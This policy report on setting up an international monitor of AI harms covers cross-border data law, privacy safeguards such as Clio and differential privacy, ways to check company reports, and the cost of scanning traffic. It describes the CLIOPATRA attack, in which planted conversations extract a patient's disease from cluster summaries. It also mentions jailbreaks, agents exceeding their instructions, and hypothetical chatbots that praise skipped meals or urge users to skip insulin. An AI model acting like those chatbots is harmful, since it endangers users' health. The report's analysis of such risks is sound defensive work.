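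Sending figures to a monitor carries less antitrust risk than sharing them with rivals, as long as the monitor doesn't pass each company's figures to the others. American regulators once published conditions under which they generally wouldn't challenge surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, none contributing more than a quarter of the total. The regulators withdrew those conditions in 2023, and AI data would often fail to meet them. Three-month-old figures are too old to spot a fraud wave as it emerges, and a single company may well supply more than a quarter of the conversations. But counts of harm are less commercially sensitive than prices, so new guidance could reasonably allow fresher data.

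### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The forum's six members signed their agreement in March 2025, so some sharing is possible under present law. Besides dangerous capabilities, it covers two kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities*, such as a *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards.
- *Threats*, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it.

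Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve filters or plan their response to an incident. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples or count of warnings. In a late 2025 review of company practices, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement worked in detail. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

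This could become a fast channel for warnings about criminals and agents. It does not cover weekly usage figures, or a chatbot that worsens users' delusions unless someone can describe the behaviour as an exploitable flaw.

### Which government could order the data

| Developer's home | Who could order data | What they could get | Could they pass it to an international monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
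| European Union | The EU's AI Office | Documents, answers to questions and access to the model | Article 78 mentions foreign regulators but not international bodies |
| United States | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and California; the AI Office if the model is on the EU market | Answers to FTC inquiries; incident reports and risk summaries | The FTC can help foreign agencies with fraud cases; California's law names only American recipients |
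| China | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries; the AI Office if the model is on the EU market | Reports of unlawful content and misuse | Only if the Chinese government agrees |

The AI Office has the clearest powers. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and *Article 92* lets it test the model, with access to source code if necessary. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

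But the office may use these powers only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, so it could more easily justify asking OpenAI about one break-in than asking every provider for weekly totals. Amendments now in force also postpone the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

In the United States, the FTC can order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about how they check companion chatbots for harm to children. So the FTC could ask for much of the data on psychological harm, but no law requires it to share what it learns with other countries.

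According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese rules from 2023 already require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, correct their models and report to the authorities, including about users' misuse. The rules are mostly meant to control information, so a report might concern banned political speech rather than organized fraud.

### Data that may not leave the country

China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. An international monitor with no police powers might fall outside that rule. However, "important data" and personal data on more than a million people must pass a government security assessment before leaving the country. Important data broadly means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health, so a table of AI failures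 at Chinese power companies could easily count.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that would give China, Russia and other "countries of concern" access to sensitive data on large numbers of Americans. For health data, the rule covers records on more than 10,000 people, even if the company has removed the names or encrypted the records. If a monitor employed an analyst living in Beijing, an American company would have to check whether the rule allowed her to see the records.

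National totals would probably be allowed under the American rule, because they contain no records about individuals. The rule also targets commercial transactions, so a free transfer to a public body might fall outside it. It already exempts data sharing under WHO's influenza surveillance system, and the Justice Department could add a similar exemption for an AI monitor. The Atlantic Council (2026) explains that the EU, by contrast, restricts data transfers because it regards data protection as a fundamental right. The Council doubts that the EU and the United States can reconcile their approaches soon.

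### Classified findings and the American position

Governments increasingly test models themselves, and some of their findings will be classified. An American executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, according to Just Security. If a review found that a model could break into a power grid, publishing the method would help attackers. Article 78 also protects national security interests and classified information. It requires police and immigration authorities that build certain high-risk systems to keep the technical documents on their own premises, where only security-cleared inspectors may see them.

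Governments can also keep secrets for worse reasons. An intelligence agency might hide a flaw in order to exploit it, or a government might want to protect its leading developer from embarrassment. Britain and the United States published their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, but K3 is a Chinese model, and they would probably be slower to publish a similar finding about one of their own.

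Intelligence agencies sometimes reduce the conflict between secrecy and sharing by writing a report in two parts, with the sources and methods above a line and a version for wider distribution below it. An AI alert could work the same way, because foreign hosts need to know which attack pattern to block, but not which agency found it or how.

No such technique can force a government to take part. Fortune reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected calls for AI regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". By 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His administration does want incident reports for itself, as its task force made clear in October. The United States might therefore collect much of the data a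 monitor needs but refuse to give an international body any right to it, much as it stayed out of the Paris Declaration.

### A harm in Kenya

The Future Society's report points out that a model developed in one country and run on servers in a second can cause harm in a third. Suppose a clinic in Nairobi sees nine students with worsening eating disorders in one term. All of them used the same Kenyan study app, which had started to praise them for skipping meals. An American company developed the app's underlying model, and a cloud firm runs it in a data centre near Dublin.

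| Record | Who holds it | Who can demand it | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | The clinic | The students themselves, or a Kenyan court | The clinic's records don't normally mention chatbots |
| Conversations and accounts | The Kenyan app | Kenya's data protection commissioner in a privacy case, or a Kenyan court | The logs show what the model wrote but not why |
| Request counts, filter flags and update dates | The cloud firm in Ireland | Irish or EU authorities, if EU law covers the case; the app, if its contract allows | Kenya has no direct power over the firm in Ireland |
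| Training changes, internal tests and other complaints | The American developer | The FTC, or the AI Office if the model is on the EU market | Neither has to investigate or to tell Kenya |
| Similar cases abroad | Other apps and clinics | Authorities in each country | Nobody combines them |

Early in an investigation, the clinic could, with the students' consent, match their diagnoses to the app's logs and find that the harmful replies began on 3 March. If the app's own instructions had not changed, investigators would suspect the model.

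The next step would be to ask the developer what changed that day. Kenyan police could seek help from the American government, but generally only over a suspected crime, and bad advice about food may not be one. A civil case is also possible. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case against Meta over Facebook posts that had allegedly fuelled violence in Ethiopia. But a Kenyan court might struggle to enforce an order for documents against a developer with no office or assets in the country.

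Under EU law, serious incidents involving high-risk systems must be reported to authorities in the member state where they happened. This incident happened in Kenya, so hosting the model in Ireland does not trigger that duty. The separate duty for developers of the most powerful models does not specify where the incident must happen, so the developer might have to tell the AI Office if it accepted that its model had caused serious harm. The office could then share confidential details with a Kenyan regulator if the two had a confidentiality arrangement. Even without one, a short alert naming the model version might be possible, because Article 78 leaves room for warnings across borders.

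Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI institutes, and could ask a fellow member to test the model for the same fault. If the old version was still available, a test might confirm that the new one praised skipped meals more often. It would not reveal whether the developer had already received complaints from Brazil and India.

Kenya has the most leverage over the app, because the app operates under Kenyan law. Kenya could require every such app to have a contract that obliges the host and developer to keep a history of model updates and answer a regulator's questions after a serious harm. A study app with 50,000 users has little chance of getting a large cloud company to agree to those terms, but the chance would be better if all 55 members of the African Union required them.

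## Could a monitor get answers without holding the raw data?

A Kenyan regulator investigating the study app would want to know whether the same model version had praised skipped meals in other countries. The developer could answer that without sending the regulator anyone's conversations. A monitor could get such answers in four ways, and each requires it to take something on trust.

| Arrangement | What leaves the company | What the monitor must take on trust |
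|---|---|---|
| Companies send totals | Counts in an agreed format | The definitions and filters behind each count, and that nothing is missing |
| Companies run the monitor's queries | Answers to questions the monitor wrote | That the company ran each query as written, on all the relevant data |
| The monitor's staff work in a secure environment | Notes and totals that pass a check on the way out | That the company loaded all the data |
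| National bodies analyse the data and forward alerts | Detailed data, but only to the national body; alerts go abroad | The company's data, and the government's willingness to pass on bad news |

Totals are the easiest to start with, but they won't include a category for a harm that nobody foresaw. Queries are more flexible, and the FDA's Sentinel already uses them with health records. The nearest AI equivalent is the pilot in which Anthropic ran studies for research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group wrote questions, Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages.

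Badly worded questions were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will find one. A monitor that asked how a chatbot had worsened each user's condition would get alarming answers about healthy people, unless the question allowed the answer "no sign of this".

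Anthropic also redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories it reviewed, including descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. Withholding these makes sense for a public release, but a monitor looking for criminal misuse would particularly want them. The pilot was also slow, with partnerships beginning in February 2026 and results appearing in August. A monitor could repeat an approved question every week, so most of the delay would come the first time the question was used.

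In a secure environment, the monitor's staff can read the text and notice when a question isn't working as intended. This suits investigations, where a few people need to read a few hundred conversations. American law may still treat this access as disclosure, because the staff see the contents.

A national body can combine data from several companies, which no company can do alone, but it might keep quiet about a local developer's failings.

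### Clio's four safeguards

If text descriptions of conversations leave the company, they must not give anyone away. Tamkin and colleagues built four safeguards into Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
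3. The model that describes each cluster has instructions to leave out private information too.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

They define private information broadly, so that it includes details pointing to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

A test of the safeguards used a model to grade how identifiable the text from 5,000 conversations was at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers. But the audit measured accidental leaks, with nobody trying to break the system.

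### Tests that tried to make summaries leak

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler system with 3,000 artificial conversations. Most contained a *canary*, such as an invented email address, that would be easy to recognise if it leaked. When the software described clusters of conversations by quoting examples, canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

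The result is encouraging for email addresses and phone numbers, but the removal software searched for text in the canaries' format. It would not have detected that a description of a patient's job and illness could identify her. The lost clusters also matter to a monitor, because a new harm would probably start in a small cluster.

A deliberate attacker is harder to stop. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. They hid one artificial medical conversation at a time among about 1,000 public chats and tried to discover the patient's disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker adds conversations designed to be clustered with the patient's and to make the cluster's description reveal what the patient said. A minimum cluster size offers little protection because the attacker supplies the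 other conversations.

With the open-weight Qwen models running the system, the attacker extracted the disease in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Claude models, it extracted the disease in 17% of cases and was always right. A model guessing from the patient's details alone was right 22% of the time, but it could not identify which guesses were correct.

The attack succeeded much less often with more data. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude models ran the system, the success rate was 26% among 1,000 chats and 2% among 100,000. Even a 2% success rate would affect many people if the attack targeted a large number of patients. The fourth safeguard, an auditing model, flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease in tests across all the model families.

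Anthropic has since paid more attention to outside attackers. It gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with its pilot results, and they could not identify any users. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical because an outsider would not know the question or the dates in advance, and random sampling would discard most of the planted text. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the study, or an acquaintance, could know its design, and that the audit did not consider such a person.

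An international monitor would be more exposed than the pilot. It would ask the same questions every week, so an attacker would know when to act, and a hostile member state could plant conversations and then read the results. In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted suggests that Clio may not need stronger mathematical protection as long as its results stay private. A monitor could therefore let a handful of analysts read Clio-style descriptions but should not circulate them to every member government.

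### Differential privacy

Even plain percentages can reveal something about one person. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a company reports that 70% of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, and leaves out the "high" category because it is too small. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was "high".

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. Take a dataset D, and a second dataset D′ that is the same except that one person's data has been added or removed. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

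Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. If ε is 1, the probability can change by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. Someone who reads the results can therefore learn very little about whether the student in Lisbon was in the data.

Companies usually meet the limit by adding random noise. Suppose 412 users in Portugal showed signs of suicidal planning. With ε = 1 and *Laplace noise*, a common kind, the published figure would fall between 409 and 415 about 95% of the time, so the error would not hide a trend.

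Repeated reports are more of a problem, because the limits add up. If a company published such a count every week with ε = 1, the total ε for someone who appeared every week could reach 52 in a year. The simplest way to keep the yearly total at 1 is to make the noise 52 times larger, but then the figure of 412 could easily be off by 150. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) uses a variant of differential privacy that gives tighter totals when a company releases many results, which can reduce the noise needed.

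### What Urania loses

Text is harder to protect than counts. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a Google project, built a differentially private alternative to Clio:

1. Software groups the conversations by topic, adding noise when it chooses the centre of each group.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The software adds noise to the keyword counts.
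4. A model writes a description of each group from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversation.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on a public set of chats. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. Coverage fell to 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5.

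The losses were also uneven. Between the two weakest settings, the number of descriptions fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which. A monitor using the method would not know whether it had dropped the conversations that showed an unusual harm.

Urania protects single conversations rather than everything one user has written, so someone who talks to a chatbot every night gets less protection than the formula implies. Urania did weaken the CLIOPATRA attack. With Claude models and an ε of 25, which is a very loose limit, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time instead of always. With Qwen models and an ε of 50, the attacker's answers were still always right.

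### A new harm that affects ten people

Suppose a chatbot starts persuading people with diabetes to skip their insulin, and ten people follow its advice in the first week. Nobody has a category for this harm yet, so the company would have to find it in the conversations and add it to its list of categories.

Adding a category can itself reveal someone. Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially private partition selection*, give the example of a phone model with a single user, whose presence alone decides whether the model appears in the results. A common solution is to count the users in each category, add Laplace noise, and publish the category only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. Harrison and Manurangsi also describe this as a popular approach. If each user counts once, the company sets the threshold so that a category with one user has a chance of only δ of getting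 through:

threshold = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million), the threshold is 1 + 17.7, or about 19 users. Desfontaines and colleagues also worked out the rule that gives every category the highest chance of publication that differential privacy allows.

| People affected | Chance of publication with the common rule | With the best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.013% |
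| 15 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 19 | 62% | 77% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The ten insulin cases would almost certainly stay hidden under either rule, so better mathematics will not solve this. Even if the limit, δ, were a thousand times larger, the common rule would publish the category only about 8% of the time.

The problem is much smaller once someone has named the harm. If "advice to skip medicine" is on a fixed list, the company can publish a noisy count for it every week, even when the true count is zero. A true count of ten would usually be published as a number between 7 and 13. As soon as one country noticed the insulin cases, a monitor could add the category to every company's list.

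Combining data before applying the threshold would also help. If three companies each had 15 cases, each would have about a 1% chance of publishing the category. A national body that added up the exact counts would have 45 cases and would almost certainly publish it.

Differential privacy protects information about people, so it mostly doesn't affect reporting on agents that exceed their instructions. If an agent's log contains no information about any individual, the company can report a single breach exactly. A count of a fraud gang's thousands of accounts would also pass the threshold easily, though a count of its first ten victims might not.

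### A separate channel for severe cases

For psychological and medical harms, a monitor would need a second channel that does not use the threshold. Anthropic does something similar when it turns off some of Clio's safeguards for safety investigations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Tamkin and colleagues add that staff review flagged conversations in a secure environment, and that Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

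A monitor could ask companies to search small clusters in this way for a short, fixed list of severe harms, such as deaths and serious injuries. If staff found the insulin cases, they would send a few named officials a notice with the model version, the chatbot's behaviour and the approximate number of people affected. The notice would not need to include names, dates or any of the conversations.

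The people in these notices would lose the mathematical privacy guarantee, and they may be the users whom exposure would hurt most. Governments would also be tempted to lengthen the list, so the treaty's limits on new categories would have to cover it. The notices still seem worthwhile for harms that can kill, because a notice about ten unnamed people reveals little and the alternative is to wait until there are about twice as many. They would still miss single cases, which Clio handles poorly, so the monitor might learn of the first death only from a doctor or a relative.

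### Checking that the answers are true

None of these methods stops a company from lying or making a mistake. Noise makes small lies easier to hide, because if a company reports 8 cases instead of 10, nobody can tell whether it lied or the noise changed the number.

A monitor could check companies' answers by keeping a secret set of artificial conversations with known answers and having companies run each query on those too. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations, its accuracy was 94% on ordinary topics but 84% on troubling ones, such as making illegal drugs. They attribute part of the gap to poorer test data. Such a check would expose a faulty filter, but a dishonest company could process the test set correctly and still leave out real cases.

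The monitor's staff could instead pose as ordinary customers, hold scripted conversations and see whether the totals changed. That would work for figures based on all traffic, but poorly for figures based on samples. If a company sampled 250,000 of 100 million conversations, an average of only one in 400 planted conversations would appear in the sample.

Independent sources are harder for a company to control. In Anthropic's pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found a correlation. A monitor could compare an application provider's request count with the number its host billed for, or a company's fraud figures with reports from banks. Outsiders can also find what a company has not reported, as they did with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used.

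Tamper-evident logs can show which software handled the data. In Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Google describes such a system for Recorder, its app for recording and transcribing speech. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, set out the technical design. It works in four steps:

1. The user's phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it.
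2. Only those programs can decrypt it, inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a computer that Google's staff cannot look into.
3. An AI model sorts the transcripts by topic, and only noisy totals leave the sealed area. In Google's published example, ε is 1 for each user.
4. Google publishes the code and records it in a public log that resists tampering, so outsiders can check that the approved code is what ran.

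With this method, a monitor might not have to trust that a company ran a query as written. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current sealed hardware has known weaknesses. The method also cannot show that the company supplied all the data. Recorder's figures, for example, cover only some transcripts from users who had switched on a sharing setting. A company could also publish a hash of each day's records, which would make later changes detectable, but not omissions made before the hash.

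Outside audits could find such omissions if the auditors chose the sample. Suppose a company reports that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania. Auditors could draw 10,000 users at random and have clinicians read their conversations in a secure environment. If the company's figure is right, the clinicians should find about seven such users, and they would be very unlikely to find 20 by chance. The audits of AI companies so far have had narrower aims. Imperial College tested whether Anthropic's results exposed users but not whether the results were accurate, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach excluded OpenAI's handling of it.

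An auditor can still miss a system that nobody mentions, so a monitor would also need employees to speak up. Reporting on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that some insiders will talk, but they can lose their jobs for talking to a journalist. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The law doesn't cover reports to an international monitor, and a falsified count of users in distress would rarely qualify as a catastrophic danger.

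## What would it cost to analyse the traffic?

Something has to read the conversations, whether a company runs a monitor's queries or auditors draw their own sample. A keyword search costs almost nothing, but it would flag an essay on suicide prevention and miss a man who calmly explains that his neighbours can hear his thoughts. A language model is better at telling such cases apart, but it needs the same expensive chips as the chatbot. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a model about as capable as the chatbot to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

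A much weaker model is good enough for most of the reading. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, assuming 1,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per conversation. AI companies charge by the token, and they charge more for writing one than for reading one. The last column below uses the current rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the successors to the two models in the original estimate.

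| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in 2024 | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising each conversation | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 | $18.00 |
| Describing the clusters | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 | $2.50 |
| Arranging clusters under headings | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 | $0.04 |
| Total | | | $48.81 | $20.54 |

The first step accounts for about nine-tenths of the estimated cost because it is the only one that covers every conversation. The estimate excludes the cost of the embeddings, the final privacy check and all staff.

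Analysing 3 million conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm at least once, would cost about $1,500 at the 2024 price and about $620 at current prices. Analysing a billion would cost about $490,000 at the 2024 price and about $205,000 at current prices. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who can wait for their results, as a monitor usually could, which would reduce the current costs to about $310 and $103,000.

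### How far falling prices will help

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs would fall 169-fold over two years, but the cost of the Clio run fell only 2.4-fold.

One reason is that Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while the Clio calculation switches to a newer and better model. Small models also have not become steadily cheaper. Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25 per million tokens read and the later Haiku 4.5 cost $1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10. The same run would have cost about $184 with Haiku 4.5. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna now costs the same as Haiku 5.5.

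A monitor that accepted summaries no better than those from 2024 could probably use an even cheaper model. But each time it switched models, it would have to pay to run the old and new ones side by side for a while.

Prices also fall at different speeds for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another. Skill at mathematics is weak evidence that a model can spot a delusion that grows over several weeks. Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows with time, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Models could already summarise chats in 2024, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for a monitor.

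Meanwhile, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API traffic grew 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace it would almost quadruple in a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Lower prices might therefore do little more than offset the growth in traffic for a monitor that reads everything. A monitor that samples would keep most of the savings, because the sample size it needs to measure a rate hardly depends on the total number of conversations.

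### Long logs, attachments and new questions

Short chats cost the least to summarise. The table shows the cost of summarising a million items of each kind with Haiku 5.5 at the half-price rate. The lengths of the reasoning and the agent's log are assumptions, while the research paper's length is Anthropic's figure for a typical PDF.

| Item | Tokens | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 1,000 | $90 |
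| The same, with the model's reasoning | 5,000 | $290 |
| Conversation about an uploaded research paper | 126,000 | $31,700 |
| Agent's log | 200,000 | $50,200 |

The agent's log is 200 times as long as the conversation but costs about 560 times as much to analyse, because Haiku 5.5's prices are five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens. A company could cut the log into three parts and pay about a fifth as much. But if the user's instruction to ask before paying was in the first part and the payment was in the third, the model might flag neither part.

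Agents that work through a screen also produce screenshots, which Anthropic bills as images. The company can transcribe voice chats before analysing them, but a transcript leaves out slurring or a frantic tone, which may be the clearest sign that someone is unwell.

New questions add to the cost. If a clinic in Nairobi reports that a chatbot has been praising users for skipping meals, companies have to search old conversations for that behaviour. Asking ten questions at once is cheaper than asking them separately, because Haiku 5.5 can reuse text it has just processed for a tenth of the usual reading price, but the saved text expires after an hour at most. Companies could instead search old summaries, which are about a tenth as long as the conversations, but a summary such as "seeks advice on diet" would not show what the chatbot replied.

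Storage is cheap by comparison. The text of a billion conversations, at about four bytes per token, would fit on one ordinary hard disk, though protecting it from thieves and governments would cost far more than the disk.

Human review is by far the most expensive option. At $75 an hour and three minutes per conversation, it costs $3.75 each, more than 40,000 times as much as using the model.

### Cheap filters and stronger models

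AI companies already scan much of their traffic to block dangerous requests, and have made the scanning much cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so for filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

1. The earlier filters added 23% to the computing needed to run the chatbot.
2. A more robust filter, which read each answer together with the question, cost about 50% more. That implies an overhead of roughly 35%.
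3. The researchers then built a *cascade*. A small model read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a model roughly three times as expensive. With other improvements, this cut the cost 5.4-fold, to about 6%.
4. Finally, they put a *probe* in the first stage. A probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while answering, so it needs almost no extra work. The final system cost over 40 times less than the filter in step 2, or a little under 1% of the chatbot's computing.

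Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind got similar savings when they looked for hacking requests. They used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The combination did better than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

A monitor could get much of this almost free by asking companies for counts from filters they already run. Probes are the cheapest way to scan everything, but they need access to the inside of the model, so the monitor would have to rely on the company it is monitoring to run them.

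Both systems also look for dangerous requests, which are often visible in a single exchange. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, so such probes could easily miss psychological harm that builds over weeks. A language model can instead read a sample of users' conversations in full. If a month of chats came to 20,000 tokens, reading a month from each of a million users would cost about $1,000.

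Even a small percentage is a large sum for the biggest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A 23% overhead on all of that spending would have been about $2.3 billion, and a 1% overhead about $100 million. The real cost would be lower, because the total also covers training and research.

### A yearly budget for five large providers

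ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each had five conversations a week, that would be 6 billion conversations. The budget below supposes that five providers together handle three times that many chats and three times Google's API traffic. It also makes these assumptions:

- *Sample*: each week, every provider supplies 10 million chats and 200,000 agents' logs, with the lengths and half-price rates above.
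- *Human review*: each week, reviewers read 10,000 flagged chats from every provider, at three minutes each, and 200 agents' logs, at an hour each.
- *Staff*: each person costs $120,000 a year and works 1,600 hours.
- *Storage*: the monitor keeps everything for a year, at $25 per terabyte per month.

| Yearly cost | Sampling | Full scan |
|---|---|---|
| Reading chats | $0.3 million | $96 million |
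| Reading agents' logs and other API traffic | $2.6 million | $2.5 billion |
| Storage | Under $0.1 million | $62 million |
| Human review | $13.7 million | $13.7 million |
| Sixty engineers, analysts, clinicians and lawyers | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Total | $24 million | $2.7 billion |

With sampling, paying people makes up almost nine-tenths of the cost, so the total would fall by only about an eighth even if the AI were free. The full scan costs more than 100 times as much, and nearly all of that is for API traffic. This estimate could be several times too low because it uses the price for short prompts. If Google's cascade worked as well for other harms, reading the traffic would cost about $52 million instead of $2.6 billion, but the companies would have to run the cascade themselves.

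The sampling budget is similar to the budgets of existing institutions. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has about 200 staff, who would also cost $24 million a year at the same rate per person. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million in initial funding to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. No body with a comparable budget could afford the full scan without the companies' help.

The cost of running models is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a sample, but it is still a serious obstacle to reading everything agents do and may become a bigger one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. If each produced one 200,000-token log a day, reading all the logs would cost about $100 million a day.

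For small providers, staff can cost far more than the analysis itself. A study app with 50,000 users, each having five conversations a week, could summarise every conversation for about $1,300 a year. But it would also need an engineer to set up the system and a clinician to check the results, and even half of each person's time would cost $120,000. The host could offer the analysis as part of its service, or the monitor could give small companies software it had already tested. A small company whose agents produced 100,000 long logs a day would have to pay about $1.8 million a year to analyse them all, so it would need to analyse a sample instead.

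### Who should pay

If the five providers split the sampling budget equally, each would pay less than $5 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on computing every hour. The companies can clearly afford it, but it is less certain that a monitor could take their money and stay independent.

Voluntary donations would be the riskiest arrangement, because a company could stop paying after an embarrassing report. Free computing credits have the same weakness. An AI monitor also could not easily support itself by selling data, as the Uppsala centre partly does, because companies would have supplied their figures in confidence.

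A compulsory fee would be safer. The European Central Bank charges the banks it supervises an annual fee to cover its supervision costs, and a bank that dislikes the ECB's findings still has to pay. But fees can influence a regulator's priorities even when they are compulsory. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, mainly to speed up reviews of new drugs. For the first ten years, it could not legally spend that money on monitoring drugs already on sale.

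Public money would avoid dependence on companies, but the monitor would still depend on governments. A country with a leading developer could threaten to withdraw its contribution, much as a company could withdraw a donation. The best arrangement is probably a compulsory fee on companies that national authorities collect and pass on to the monitor under a budget fixed for several years. Companies should have no role in setting the budget or choosing staff. Authorities should base the fee on revenue, because charging by conversations or agent hours would give companies a reason to understate the exposure figures the monitor needs.

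Companies should also cover the computing cost of queries on their own servers, since otherwise they could discourage awkward questions by charging a lot for each one. But the monitor should choose the model that reads the conversations. A model from the same company might share the chatbot's faults, and one that flatters users might not flag flattery as a problem. Using a rival company's model could mean sending private conversations to that rival. An open-weight model that the monitor has tested, running on the company's own servers, would avoid both problems.
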